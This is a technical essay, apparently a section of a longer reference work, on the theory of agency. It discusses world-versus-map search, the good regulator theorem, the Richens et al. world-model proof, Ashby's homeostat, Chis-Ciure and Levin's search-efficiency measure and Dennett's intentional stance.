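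The finished table is itself a rule that gives one action for each temperature and time of day, 4,800 entries in all. An electrician could install it in a device that did no planning, and that device would follow the same schedule and recover in the same way if someone opened a window. The two devices would differ only when something changed that the table did not cover, such as the price of electricity. The planning thermostat could then work out a new table, while the other device would need someone to do it.

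### Searching the world and searching a map

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, helps explain this difference by distinguishing systems that search the world directly from systems that search a map of it. A thermostat searches the world, in roughly Moore's sense, while a route planner searches a map.

His main example is a pile of rocks. Someone wants the rock whose weight comes closest to a reference weight without exceeding it. With a balance, they can compare each rock with the reference, discard any that are too heavy, and keep the heaviest of the rest. Or they can weigh every rock on a scale, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and have a computer search the list the same way. They must then go back to the pile to find the right rock. The algorithm is the same in both cases, but it searches the rocks themselves in the first and a list of their weights in the second.

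Wentworth claims that maps generalize. Someone can weigh the rocks before knowing the task, then use the same spreadsheet of weights to find the heaviest rock or a set of rocks that adds up to a given weight. With 100 rocks and 20 different reference weights, the balance could require almost 4,000 comparisons, while the spreadsheet needs 100 weighings and the computer does the rest. Similarly, making a street map to find one route would waste effort, but thousands of people can use the finished map for different journeys.

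Searching the world has the advantage of depending on fewer assumptions. Someone using a scale might not notice it drifting, or might pick up the wrong rock at the end, and neither mistake is possible with a balance alone. This also explains why many feedback controllers work well even when their designers' model of the system is slightly wrong, as the energy rule does when its value for the mass is slightly off.

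One reader doubted that the distinction was real, because a map is also a physical object and all that changes is where the system stores its information. That is true of the spreadsheet, but someone can reorder it in a second without moving any rocks. Another reader pointed out that the person making the map has to guess what it will be for. Maps generalize only to tasks that depend on what somebody chose to record, so a list of weights doesn't help anyone find the most beautiful rock.

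The planning thermostat's map is its model of how fast the room warms and cools, which lets it handle a new tariff or a new bedtime. The pendulum's energy rule is more limited. Changing its target energy would change the width of the swing the pendulum settles into, but the rule cannot bring the bob to the top at exactly noon. A planner with the equation of motion could at least look for a way to do that.

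### The good regulator theorem

Maps are so useful that a successful controller might have to contain one. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have proved something close to this. They use "regulator" to mean anything that acts to keep an outcome steady. According to their theorem, a regulator that does its job as well and as simply as possible must be isomorphic with whatever it controls, meaning that the two share the same structure. Such a regulator would therefore have to model the system it controls.

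Success here means making the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a regulator heats a room in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and cools the room in hot weather, so that it is always comfortable. Each kind of weather has its own action, so the regulator's behaviour mirrors the weather, and this mirroring is a model in the theorem's sense.

Conant and Ashby's argument also depends on a condition of simplicity. If two actions would produce exactly the same outcome, a regulator that chose between them at random would be just as successful, but the argument excludes it as needlessly complicated. Conant and Ashby therefore proved only that the simplest of the best regulators assign one action to each state of the system, which is a much weaker claim than their paper's title suggests.

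Even this one action need not differ between states. In a house so well insulated that it stays comfortable in any weather, the best regulator does nothing all year. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection too, noting that a regulator could satisfy the theorem by responding the same way to everything. Such a regulator would count as a model of the weather without containing any information about it.

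Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper, because the theorem does not use "making a model" in its usual sense. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that readers still disagree about what the original paper shows, partly because it uses unusual notation and never states its result clearly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to cases where chance affects the outcome even after the regulator has acted, but this alone does not strengthen the theorem's idea of a model.

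*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) extends the criticism to a related result in control theory. The internal model principle holds, roughly, that a controller can cancel a disturbance completely only if it contains something that behaves like the disturbance. For example, a heating controller can cancel a constant heat leak by adding up past errors until its output matches the leak. The running total then stays constant, as the leak does, so it counts as a model of the leak. Thobani argues that both results define "internal model" so loosely that the term applies to systems that do not use one, and so neither is evidence that agents need internal models.

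Wentworth proposed a stronger version of the theorem, in which the regulator gathers information before it knows which task it will have, so it has to keep whatever might turn out to be useful. The person weighing rocks in advance is in the same situation. In this version, the need for a model depends on having many possible goals.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Some roboticists have denied that intelligent machines need models. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot could simply keep looking at it. iRobot, the company he co-founded, had sold more than 10 million Roomba vacuum cleaners by the time Moore was writing. Moore adds that Brooks took this position partly to make a point, and that his designs did include internal models, such as maps.

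Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, try to answer the question mathematically. They assume a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always knows what state it is in, and it always chooses the same action given the same history and goal.

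An agent in this setting receives a goal made up of subgoals, which it must achieve in order. A cleaning robot might have to reach the kitchen at some point and turn on the dishwasher in the step after that. The number of subgoals is the *depth* of the goal. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance is at least 90 per cent of the best possible.

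The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained. It shows that an investigator who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can still estimate the probability of every outcome of every action. Here, "world model" means this set of estimates, which is narrower than common usage. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators.

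The investigator gets the estimates by offering the agent a kind of bet. Suppose a robot faces a sticking door that opens 70 per cent of the time when pushed. The investigator, who does not know this number, gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- press a red button, then push the door on ten separate occasions and have it open at most k times
- press a blue button, then push the door on ten separate occasions and have it open more than k times.

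An ideal robot picks the more likely alternative. If k is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35 per cent, so it presses the blue button. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 62 per cent, so it presses the red one. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the investigator can infer that the probability is near 0.7. The robot never has to push the door, because the investigator needs only its choice of button.

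Ten pushes would not distinguish a probability of 0.7 from one of 0.73, because the robot would switch at 7 in both cases. With 100 pushes, it would switch at 70 in one case and at 73 in the other. Longer goals therefore reveal more. If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, with one subgoal for the button and two for each push. For a door with p = 0.7, the formula gives these limits:

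| Depth of goal | Agent at least 90% as good as the best | Agent at least 10% as good as the best |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.153 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.048 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.046 |

Making the goals 100 times as long reduces the maximum error to a tenth, so even an agent that usually does badly reveals an accurate model if its guarantee extends to long enough goals. The model can still be inaccurate about rare events. If an action has one chance in a thousand of breaking the door, an agent in the middle row of the first column could be wrong by 0.0033, more than three times the probability, so its model might give the door no chance of breaking.

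Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. Their result covers many goals in a single world, whereas Altair conjectures that a process which succeeds in many different worlds must build a model of the one it is in. An earlier proof by Richens and Everitt comes closer to that conjecture. It shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its surroundings must have learned which things cause which. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than handling many goals.

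### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

The proof does not cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues show that no method could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

Suppose a robot can press one of two buttons, and its goal is for a door to be open at the next moment. It needs to know only which button is more likely to open the door. If it presses the left button, an investigator learns that this button is at least as likely to work as the right one. But both might work 1 per cent of the time, or both 99 per cent, and the robot's choice would be perfect in either case, so it sets no limit on either probability. Richens and colleagues' proof uses the same idea by constructing worlds in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is perfect.

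Longer goals avoid this problem because they can connect a choice now with how often something happens later. When the robot chooses between the red and blue buttons, it compares how often the door opens with how often it doesn't, so it cannot choose well without knowing roughly how often the door opens.

A simple thermostat reacts to the current temperature and has no longer-term goals, so the theorem does not imply that it contains a model of the room. The planning thermostat contains a model only because its designer put one there. The theorem does not apply to it because it has a single goal, to keep the room comfortable cheaply. The theorem also does not apply to an ordinary chess program, which plans many moves ahead but has only one goal. It is about agents that can pursue many goals, and it cannot be used to test whether something is an agent.

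### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results from any state. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each length. They then used a simpler version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

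More experience led to better estimates. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Longer goals also helped. For the most experienced agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, but only to 0.031 at depth 600.

These agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely at some goals. The method worked anyway, which suggests that doing well on average is enough. Each agent had already built an explicit model from its experience and used it to choose its actions. The method had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that an investigator can recover a model from behaviour alone, but it does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would develop one.

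### An extension to random and blind agents

Cifuentes (2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Cifuentes works at Dovetail, a group that counts pendulums as optimizers on its page on defining optimization.

Cifuentes first allows the agent to choose at random. The agent could toss a coin between the red and blue buttons. One alternative or the other must happen, so the coin gives it a 50 per cent chance of success, which is at least half the best possible chance. An investigator would learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be less than one half, so that the agent has to do better than the coin. The investigator can then recover the probabilities, though with a larger possible error than before.

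He also shows that much simpler bets are enough if the agent does not choose at random. The investigator can ask whether the robot would rather have the door open several times in a row or stay shut several times in a row. With p = 0.7, three openings in a row have a 34 per cent chance and one failure has a 30 per cent chance, so an ideal robot prefers the three openings. Four openings in a row have a 24 per cent chance, so it prefers one failure to four openings. These two answers, from goals of depth 9 or less, place p between 0.68 and 0.72. The error also shrinks faster than Richens and colleagues' bound as the goals get longer.

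Cifuentes's third result is that the theorem holds even if the agent cannot see what state it is in. A robot with no working sensors can still have the best possible chance of success because the goals have no time limit. After pressing the button, it can move at random and will keep coming back to the door. It only needs to know how likely the door is to open, which it uses to choose the button.

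He points out that this depends on defining goals by what really happens, so that a robot can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals concerned only what the robot observed, a robot with no working sensors could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. He adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to hurry.

### What it means to contain a model

The extension makes it clearer that the theorem depends on its choice of goals. The goals in the proof are bets on how often each action works, so an agent that is good at all of them must know the odds. An agent that is good only at ordinary errands might not have to know them. Richens and colleagues reply that their proof needs only a small set of simple goals and that other sets would probably work as well, but they leave identifying those other sets to future research.

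They also say that the theorem does not show what an agent does with its model. It proves that somebody could extract the model from the agent's choices. An agent that looked up every choice in an enormous table, much like the device with the planning thermostat's 4,800 entries, would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything. An agent can therefore have a world model in this sense without searching it.

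The theorem's measure of success also doesn't depend on how long an agent takes. In the experiment's world there are 100 combinations of state and action, and a list of ten errands might require ten of these in order. A robot that wandered at random would eventually complete any such list with probability 1. If it visited every state equally often, it would need roughly 100 steps for each errand and 1,000 for the whole list. A planner that knew the routes would probably finish far sooner, but both robots would get a perfect score under the theorem's measure.

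## How much better than blind trial a system searches

Perhaps a system counts as an agent if it reaches its goals after trying very little of a large space, as a planner does when it saves time over a robot wandering at random. A useful starting point is a machine that finds what it needs by blind trial, and so saves almost no time.

### The homeostat

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who later co-wrote the good regulator paper, built a machine called the homeostat, which he describes in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. When a magnet turns away from its central position, its unit sends a current to the other three units, which pushes their magnets. The settings on each connection fix the direction and strength of the push. With some combinations of settings, the magnets return to the centre whenever someone moves them, but with others the movements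 grow until the magnets swing all the way out.

Ashby then let the machine change its own settings. He gave each unit a rotating switch with 25 positions, wired to values taken from a table of random numbers, so the four switches offered 390,625 (25⁴) combinations. When a magnet turned about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moved that unit's switch to its next position. The switch moved again every two or three seconds until a setting brought the magnet back.

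In one test, Ashby ran a single unit and reversed a connection by hand, which sent the magnet out of control. The first new setting happened to fix the problem. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed and the fourth worked.

Ashby compares the homeostat to an aeroplane's automatic pilot. Both could keep a plane level in rough air. If a mechanic connects the ailerons (the flaps that control roll) backwards, the automatic pilot makes every roll worse and never stops doing so. The homeostat also makes the roll worse at first, but the growing roll triggers new settings until one levels the plane. Ashby calls a system that can do this *ultrastable*. It has a feedback loop that corrects errors and a second one that replaces the first when it fails, much like the second-order regulators that Wang and colleagues describe.

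The second loop searches the world directly, with no map to predict what a setting will do, so it has to try each setting out. Ashby admits that this could be fatal. If one position of the magnets released a powerful spring, the homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position. The homeostat also usually loses its adaptation to one environment when it adapts to a second, so it has to start again if the first returns.

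### Waiting for every part to come right

Blind trial also takes time, which Ashby thought was the most serious difficulty. Suppose each combination of settings has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and the machine needs one combination that is stable in all of them. If the search takes a second on average for one environment, it takes 100 seconds for three and 3.2 billion centuries for twenty.

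He makes the point more generally with a system of N parts, each of which has a chance p of becoming stable in any second. How long the whole system takes depends on how the parts are connected:

| How the parts become stable | Average wait | With N = 1,000 and p = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | (1/p)ᴺ seconds | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | N/p seconds | 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes |
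| All in parallel, each keeping its success | Grows with the logarithm of N | About 11 seconds |

For the parallel case, Ashby gives only a rough figure of 1/p, which is how long a single part takes. The slowest of a thousand parts takes longer, about 11 seconds on average, because about 500 parts are still unstable after one second, 250 after two, and so on. Ashby's printed figures for the last two rows are 8 minutes and half a second. He seems to have multiplied by p where his formulas divide by it, but this hardly affects the contrast with the first row.

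Ashby's example is a person watching the last digits of passing number plates, hoping to see 0 to 9 in order. If ten cars in a row must show the whole sequence, the wait is about 10 billion cars. If the person can wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, it is about 100 cars (Ashby says fifty). A crystal also forms step by step. Each molecule that happens to arrive in the right position can stick, whether or not the others are in place, so the crystal doesn't need billions of molecules to fall into place at once, which would never happen.

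The thousand-part system has the same number of possible arrangements in every row of the table. The rows differ in whether a part can keep a good setting while the others are still wrong. The difficulty of searching a space therefore depends more on how its parts affect each other than on its size. Dynamic programming relies on a similar but partial independence between the earlier and later hours of the planning thermostat's schedule.

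A system whose parts are completely independent cannot coordinate them. Ashby describes an experiment in which a sea anemone received pieces of meat and pieces of filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of its mouth. After eight or ten trials, that side rejected the paper, but the other side still accepted it and had to learn separately. Chewing requires more connection between parts, because the right tongue movement depends on what the teeth are doing. Ashby concluded that a brain needs parts that are independent some of the time. *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (Ashby, 1956) records what he considered a better proof that the parts that learn have to be separate.

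### Search efficiency

Robert Chis-Ciure, a consciousness researcher at the University of Sussex, and Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, have proposed a way to measure how much better than blind trial a system does. They want to compare the intelligence of cells, tissues and animals without assuming that intelligence requires a brain. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, extend a theory of human problem-solving that Newell and Simon published in 1972. They define a problem space as

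P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩

The five parts are:

- S, the states that matter to the problem, including the starting states and the goal states
- O, the operators, which are elementary moves from one state to another, each with a cost
- C, the constraints, which list the moves that are physically impossible in each state
- E, the evaluation, which scores states by the system's own objectives
- H, the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the system looks.

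S is close to what this reference calls a configuration space. A system searches P by moving through the states in S, so it does not have to compare options before it acts. The definition is therefore closer to Moore's idea of search than to Hubinger and colleagues' idea.

Search efficiency, K, compares two average costs of reaching the goal:

K = log₁₀(cost of a random walk ÷ cost of the system's own policy)

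A system that uses as many resources as a random walk scores 0, one that uses a tenth as many scores 1, and one that uses a thousandth as many scores 3. A negative score means that the system uses more resources than the random walk. The random walk has to take place in the same problem space, with the same possible moves and the same resource requirements.

Ashby's table shows how large K can become without any planning. Suppose someone wants a thousand coins to show heads, and after each round tosses again only the coins that show tails. This takes about 11 rounds. Tossing every coin in every round would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rounds, so K is about 300 for the first method. The person using it doesn't predict anything or compare options, and needs fewer rounds only because they leave the heads alone.

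The homeostat scores about 0 for its search through its settings because it tries them at random, which is roughly what the baseline does. Yet it would level the plane that the automatic pilot cannot. K measures how efficiently a system finds its goal, but not whether it keeps searching when its usual method fails.

### An amoeba following a chemical

The first biological case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider a cell that has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. For the blind search, they use measurements of how fast these cells spread when they crawl at random, which is 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They take the time for a cell following the chemical to be about 100 seconds, so

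K = log₁₀(15,000 ÷ 100) to log₁₀(20,000 ÷ 100) = 2.18 to 2.30

This makes the amoeba 150 to 200 times as efficient as a random walk. The result depends slightly on the formula for the random walk. A common alternative would halve the blind time and lower K by 0.3.

However, the figure of 100 seconds looks too low. According to the same paper, the cell moves by pushing out extensions about 3 micrometres long, roughly one every 15 seconds. Even if each extension moved the cell 3 micrometres straight towards the target, travelling 100 micrometres would take about 500 seconds. K would then be about 1.5 to 1.6, a saving of 30 to 40 times, which is still much better than chance.

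### A flatworm growing a new head

In the second case, researchers kept the flatworm *Dugesia japonica* in a barium chloride solution, and about 83 per cent of the worms lost their heads within three days. The worms began to regrow them after about 15 days, and by day 37 they had new heads that tolerated barium. After 30 days in fresh water they lost this tolerance, and a second exposure destroyed their heads within a day, so the change was not genetic.

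The new heads differed from ordinary ones in the activity of about 2,700 genes, or 1.98 per cent of the 138,026 gene sequences on record for the species. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires a coordinated change in just ten of these. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. A worm fragment has about 100,000 stem cells, and each divides about once every 30 hours. If every cell tried a new combination each time it divided, trying them all would take

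5.6 × 10²⁷ ÷ 100,000 × 30 hours ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ seconds

The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds, which gives a K of about 21. This is the "sextillion-fold" saving in the paper's abstract. (The text also calls it "ten-billion-fold" at one point, which does not match the calculation.)

Chis-Ciure and Levin describe this estimate as extremely conservative, and in some ways it is. They let the blind search start with the 2,700 genes that turned out to respond, and require only ten of them to change. But they also assume that only one combination works and that its ten changes are useless separately. No experiment they describe shows this, and changing the assumptions moves the score a long way:

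| What a blind search has to find | K |
|---|---|
| Ten genes out of 2,700, changed together | 21 |
| Five genes out of 2,700, changed together | 9 |
| Twenty genes out of 2,700, changed together | 44 |
| Ten genes out of all 138,026, changed together | 38 |
| Ten genes out of 2,700, each found separately | −1.5 |

The last row applies Ashby's argument to the worm. Suppose each of the ten changes helps a little by itself and the worm can keep it. With 100,000 cells trying one gene each, a single 30-hour round would cover all 2,700 genes about 37 times. This is faster than the worm's 37 days, so the worm would score below chance. The comparison is a little unfair, because the worm also spends much of that time growing a head, but a score of 21 mostly reflects the assumption that the ten genes depend on one another. That assumption is worth testing, for instance by changing the genes one at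 a time and checking whether the worm tolerates more barium.

Both searches are measured by how long they take, although the paper presents K as a measure of energy or other physical work. Time is a fair substitute only if the system uses energy at about the same rate in both.

The horizon is less convincing than the K score, because Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate it from natural delays. The chemical takes about a third of a second to diffuse across an amoeba, which gives a horizon of one step of 0.3 seconds. One phase of the flatworm's cell cycle lasts six hours, which gives about 22,000 steps of one second. They interpret the flatworm's longer horizon as greater predictive depth. By the same method, a simple thermostat that checked the temperature every second in a room that took an hour to respond would have a horizon of 3,600 steps, although it predicts nothing. The horizon does not appear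 in the formula for K, so this problem does not affect the amoeba's or the flatworm's K score.

### A ball in a long valley

A ball rolling down a valley is a useful test of the measure, because hardly anyone would call it an agent. Suppose the slope is 1,000 cells long, with a wall at the top and the goal at the bottom. A random walk that starts at the top and is equally likely to go up or down at each step needs about a million steps to reach the bottom. The ball needs a thousand, so if each step costs the same,

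K = log₁₀(1,000,000 ÷ 1,000) = 3

The ball therefore scores higher than the amoeba, partly because it has further to go. On a slope ten cells long, which is closer to the amoeba's journey, it would score 1. The score also depends on how finely we divide the slope. If we divide the same slope into a million cells, the random walk needs 10¹² steps and the ball needs a million, so the ball scores 6. The amoeba's score doesn't depend on such a choice, because its baseline comes from measurements in micrometres and seconds.

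If we instead measure the search by the energy drawn from an internal store, the problem gets worse, because the ball uses none and K has no upper limit.

Chis-Ciure and Levin do not discuss a rolling ball, but their definitions suggest three possible reasons to exclude it. One is that the evaluation has to reflect objectives "inherent to the problem-solving system", such as its survival, and a ball has nothing at stake in reaching the bottom of a valley. This excludes the ball, but for the same reason that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde would, and the reason has nothing to do with search. The formula for K is the same whether or not the goal matters to the system.

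Their definition of intelligence also requires a system to reach its goal "despite unforeseen obstacles". They take this from William James, who thought intelligence meant reaching a fixed end by varying the means. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) similarly defines flexible intelligence as the capacity to pursue goals under many conditions. The ball has only one way to reach the bottom, so a fence stops it.

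This requirement isn't in the formula either, but it is easy to add. Suppose the slope is wide and the fence has a gap somewhere. A random walker will eventually find the gap, while the ball may rest against the fence forever. If we average over many slopes and the ball gets stuck on even one, its average cost is infinite and K is minus infinity, which is far worse than blind trial. This version would need a time limit, because otherwise one animal that died on the way would give its whole species the same score. We would also have to test the amoeba with obstacles, since the calculation of its score includes none.

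The third reason comes from the constraints, which the random walk has to obey too. A ball released on a slope cannot start by rolling uphill, so we could list every uphill move as physically impossible. The random walk would then also go straight down in a thousand steps, and the ball would score 0.

The same reasoning would give the amoeba a score of 0 too. The molecules inside the cell and the chemical around it also determine where it goes next, and if all of this counts as a constraint, the random walk has no choices left. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that living systems can look like "just physics" when we study their parts, and say that problem-solving appears at a higher scale. But a ball's position on a slope is also a high-level description, because it ignores the ball's atoms.

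A better reason for treating the two differently is that an amoeba still crawls about at random when nothing guides it, whereas a ball on level ground stays where it is. Biologists have measured how fast unguided amoebae spread, and comparing this with an amoeba's path towards cyclic AMP shows how much it gains from detecting the chemical. The ball has no random walk to use for such a comparison. This resembles the earlier test of disconnecting a thermostat's sensor to see whether the furnace still works. Both tests look for a control connection, which the amoeba has and the ball lacks, so the distinction doesn't depend on K.

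Ashby was willing to put the ball and the brain in the same class. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online essay about his work, quotes his claim that every isolated system whose present state determines its next one is "selective", because it moves towards equilibrium. The essay objects that some chaotic systems pass through nearly all their possible states without settling. The frictionless pendulum does not settle either. But the claim does fit a ball with friction and a growing crystal. The crystal would get an enormous K if the baseline required all its molecules to fall into place at once.

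K also doesn't show where a policy came from. The planning thermostat and the device that followed its finished table would get the same score if K were calculated from the electricity used for heating. Likewise, the flatworm might be searching for a response to barium, or it might be using a general stress response that its ancestors evolved. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that worms would not typically have met this kind of disturbance during their evolution, which makes a ready-made response to barium unlikely but does not rule out a general one.

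### Choosing the space and the baseline

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K always depends on the problem space the observer chooses, and they write that it is "only as good as the null model", meaning the random baseline. In their example, a small piece of brain tissue has 10,000 neurons and a million synapses, the connections between neurons. A random walk could move through possible synapse strengths, firing rates, or entire sequences of spikes. Each choice would give a very different number of states, and therefore a different K.

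They mainly defend the measure by arguing that researchers who use it have to state these choices and calculate what difference they make. The flatworm example supports this, since the paper gives enough detail for anyone to recalculate K with different assumptions. They also argue that their estimates are conservative, and that calling a cell intelligent is justified if the description leads to new discoveries. They accept that such descriptions are relative to an observer, as in Daniel Dennett's intentional stance.

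This defence works well for systems that share a problem space. If two amoebas cover the same 100 micrometres, one in 100 seconds and the other in 200, their scores differ by log₁₀ 2, or 0.3. The time a random walk would take cancels out, so nobody has to agree on it. Biologists could measure how much a damaged receptor slows a cell this way, but comparing the two times directly would work just as well.

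The baseline does not cancel when the problem spaces differ, which is when a common scale would be most useful. The flatworm's 21 comes from a search through combinations of genes and the amoeba's 2 from a search across a surface, so the difference between them is not evidence that the worm is 10¹⁹ times as intelligent.

Blind searchers can move in different ways, and some find a target faster than others. *Lévy walkers inside spherical shells with absorbing boundaries* (2026) simulates random searchers that mix many short steps with occasional very long ones. How quickly they find a target depends on how common the long steps are, although none of them has any information about where the target is. Chis-Ciure and Levin specify an unbiased random walk as the blind searcher, but this is a convention, and a different choice would change every score.

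They also say that scores can be added across the stages of a complex search, provided the savings at each stage multiply, which is a demanding condition. Suppose a system cuts one stage from 100 steps to 10 and the next from 1,000 to 10, which gives scores of 1 and 2. If the stages follow one another, the random walk takes 1,100 steps in total and the system takes 20, so the overall score is about 1.7 instead of 3. The savings multiply when a blind search has to get every stage right at once, so whether scores can be added again depends on how the parts of the problem are connected.

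Computer scientists have a measure that needs no random baseline. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) uses it to compare programs that solve a puzzle by fitting pieces into a cube. The effective branching factor, b, is roughly how many new partial solutions a program generates from each one it already has. For a search six levels deep that generates N partial solutions in all,

1 + b + b² + b³ + b⁴ + b⁵ + b⁶ = N

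A program that generates 1,093 partial solutions has a b of 3, and one that generates 127 has a b of 2, so the second searches more selectively. A rolling ball generates no partial solutions, so it gets no score. But an amoeba that just follows a chemical gets no score either, and K was proposed to include systems like the amoeba.

There seems to be no published critique of K itself yet, though Chis-Ciure and Levin answer several critics of the wider research programme. Fred Adams argues that researchers stretch words such as "memory" and "decision" when they apply them to cells, because real cognition involves representations that can be wrong. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that flatworms store an electrical pattern that determines how many heads will grow after an injury. By altering this pattern, researchers have produced one-headed worms that regenerate with two heads when cut. The pattern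 therefore represents something other than the worm's current body. This is a reasonable answer to Adams, but it relies on what the worm stores, and the worm's K would be the same without the stored pattern. Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that K does not automatically amount to cognition in Adams's demanding sense.

Carrie Figdor objects that researchers ascribe mental functions to very different organisms too freely, without enough attention to how each one evolved. Chis-Ciure and Levin respond that the constraints, costs and time limits in a problem space come from measurements of the particular organism. This is largely true of the amoeba, whose rate of random movement comes from experiments, but less true of the flatworm, because the requirement that ten genes change together was an assumption. *Cognition spaces* (2026), which Levin co-wrote, still says there is no unified framework for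 comparing cognitive systems, and proposes comparing them along several organisational and informational dimensions.

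## Whether the difference lies in the system or in its description

Search efficiency depends on the problem space an observer chooses, and some philosophers and computer scientists think agency does too. If they are right, examining a thermostat is not enough to determine whether it is an agent, because the answer also depends on how people describe it and what they want to predict.

### Dennett's thermostat

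The best-known account of this kind is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. People take the *intentional stance* towards something when they predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. The alternatives are the *physical stance*, which uses the laws of physics, and the *design stance*, which assumes that a thing works as its maker intended. Someone playing against a chess program usually takes the intentional stance and asks which move would help the program win, because working out what its circuits will do would take far too long.

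In *True Believers*, Dennett describes two opposing views of what it is to have a belief. On one view, whether someone has a belief is an objective fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a virus. On the other, it is more like whether they have style or talent, so the answer depends on the interests of whoever is asking. Dennett takes a position between the two, holding that how well the intentional stance predicts a system is an objective fact, but that there is no further fact about which beliefs the system really has.

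By this standard, even a thermostat has perhaps half a dozen beliefs and desires. It can believe that the room is too cold and want the boiler on, but it has no concept of a room or a boiler. If someone connected its input to a float in a water tank and its output to a valve, it would control the water level without any internal change. Its internal state amounts to no more than "something is too low, so switch something on", which fits either task.

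Suppose the device can also detect whether the people in the room are shivering, and can order more fuel. If it were connected to a water tank instead, most of what it detects and does would no longer make sense. Each added sensor or effector (a part that acts on the world) rules out some tasks that its states could otherwise fit. With enough of them, only one interpretation works in practice, and it becomes natural to say that the device has beliefs about this room and this boiler.

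As a device gains sensors, the share of possible tasks it can be interpreted as performing shrinks quickly. A device with one switch and one sensor that gives two possible readings can follow four rules, since each reading can set the switch to on or off. If we pick another on-off task at random, the chance that the same rule suits it is one in four. With ten such sensors there are 1,024 combinations of readings, and the chance falls to one in 2¹⁰²⁴.

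This connects agency to the richness of a system's possible states, counting only the states that affect what it does. Ten copies of the same sensor would not narrow anything, and neither would the thousand cells of the cooling metal bar.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Dennett did not give a way to calculate how much the intentional stance helps. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg do this by comparing two kinds of prediction. To describe a system as a device, an observer gives a rule that leads directly from its inputs to its outputs. To describe it as an agent, the observer gives a goal and assumes that the system usually chooses the best action for reaching it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

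P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The term P(behaviour | agent) is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the goals under consideration. The corresponding term for devices averages over all the rules.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. These make 24 combinations, and with four possible moves for each there are 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, rules without any randomness. As an agent, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and sometimes makes a mistake. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probability of each path, so a lower score means a better prediction:

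| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. The agent description is also more probable for the triangle that took a roundabout route, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to produce that path.

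Two of the results depend heavily on which descriptions the observer allows. The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau, McGill and Legg included agents that occasionally switch goals. Without them, the agent score was 92.1 and the device description won. For the random moves, the formula gives a 92 per cent chance of a device, but neither description fits the moves well. Assuming that all four moves are equally likely every time gives a score of 138.6, better than both.

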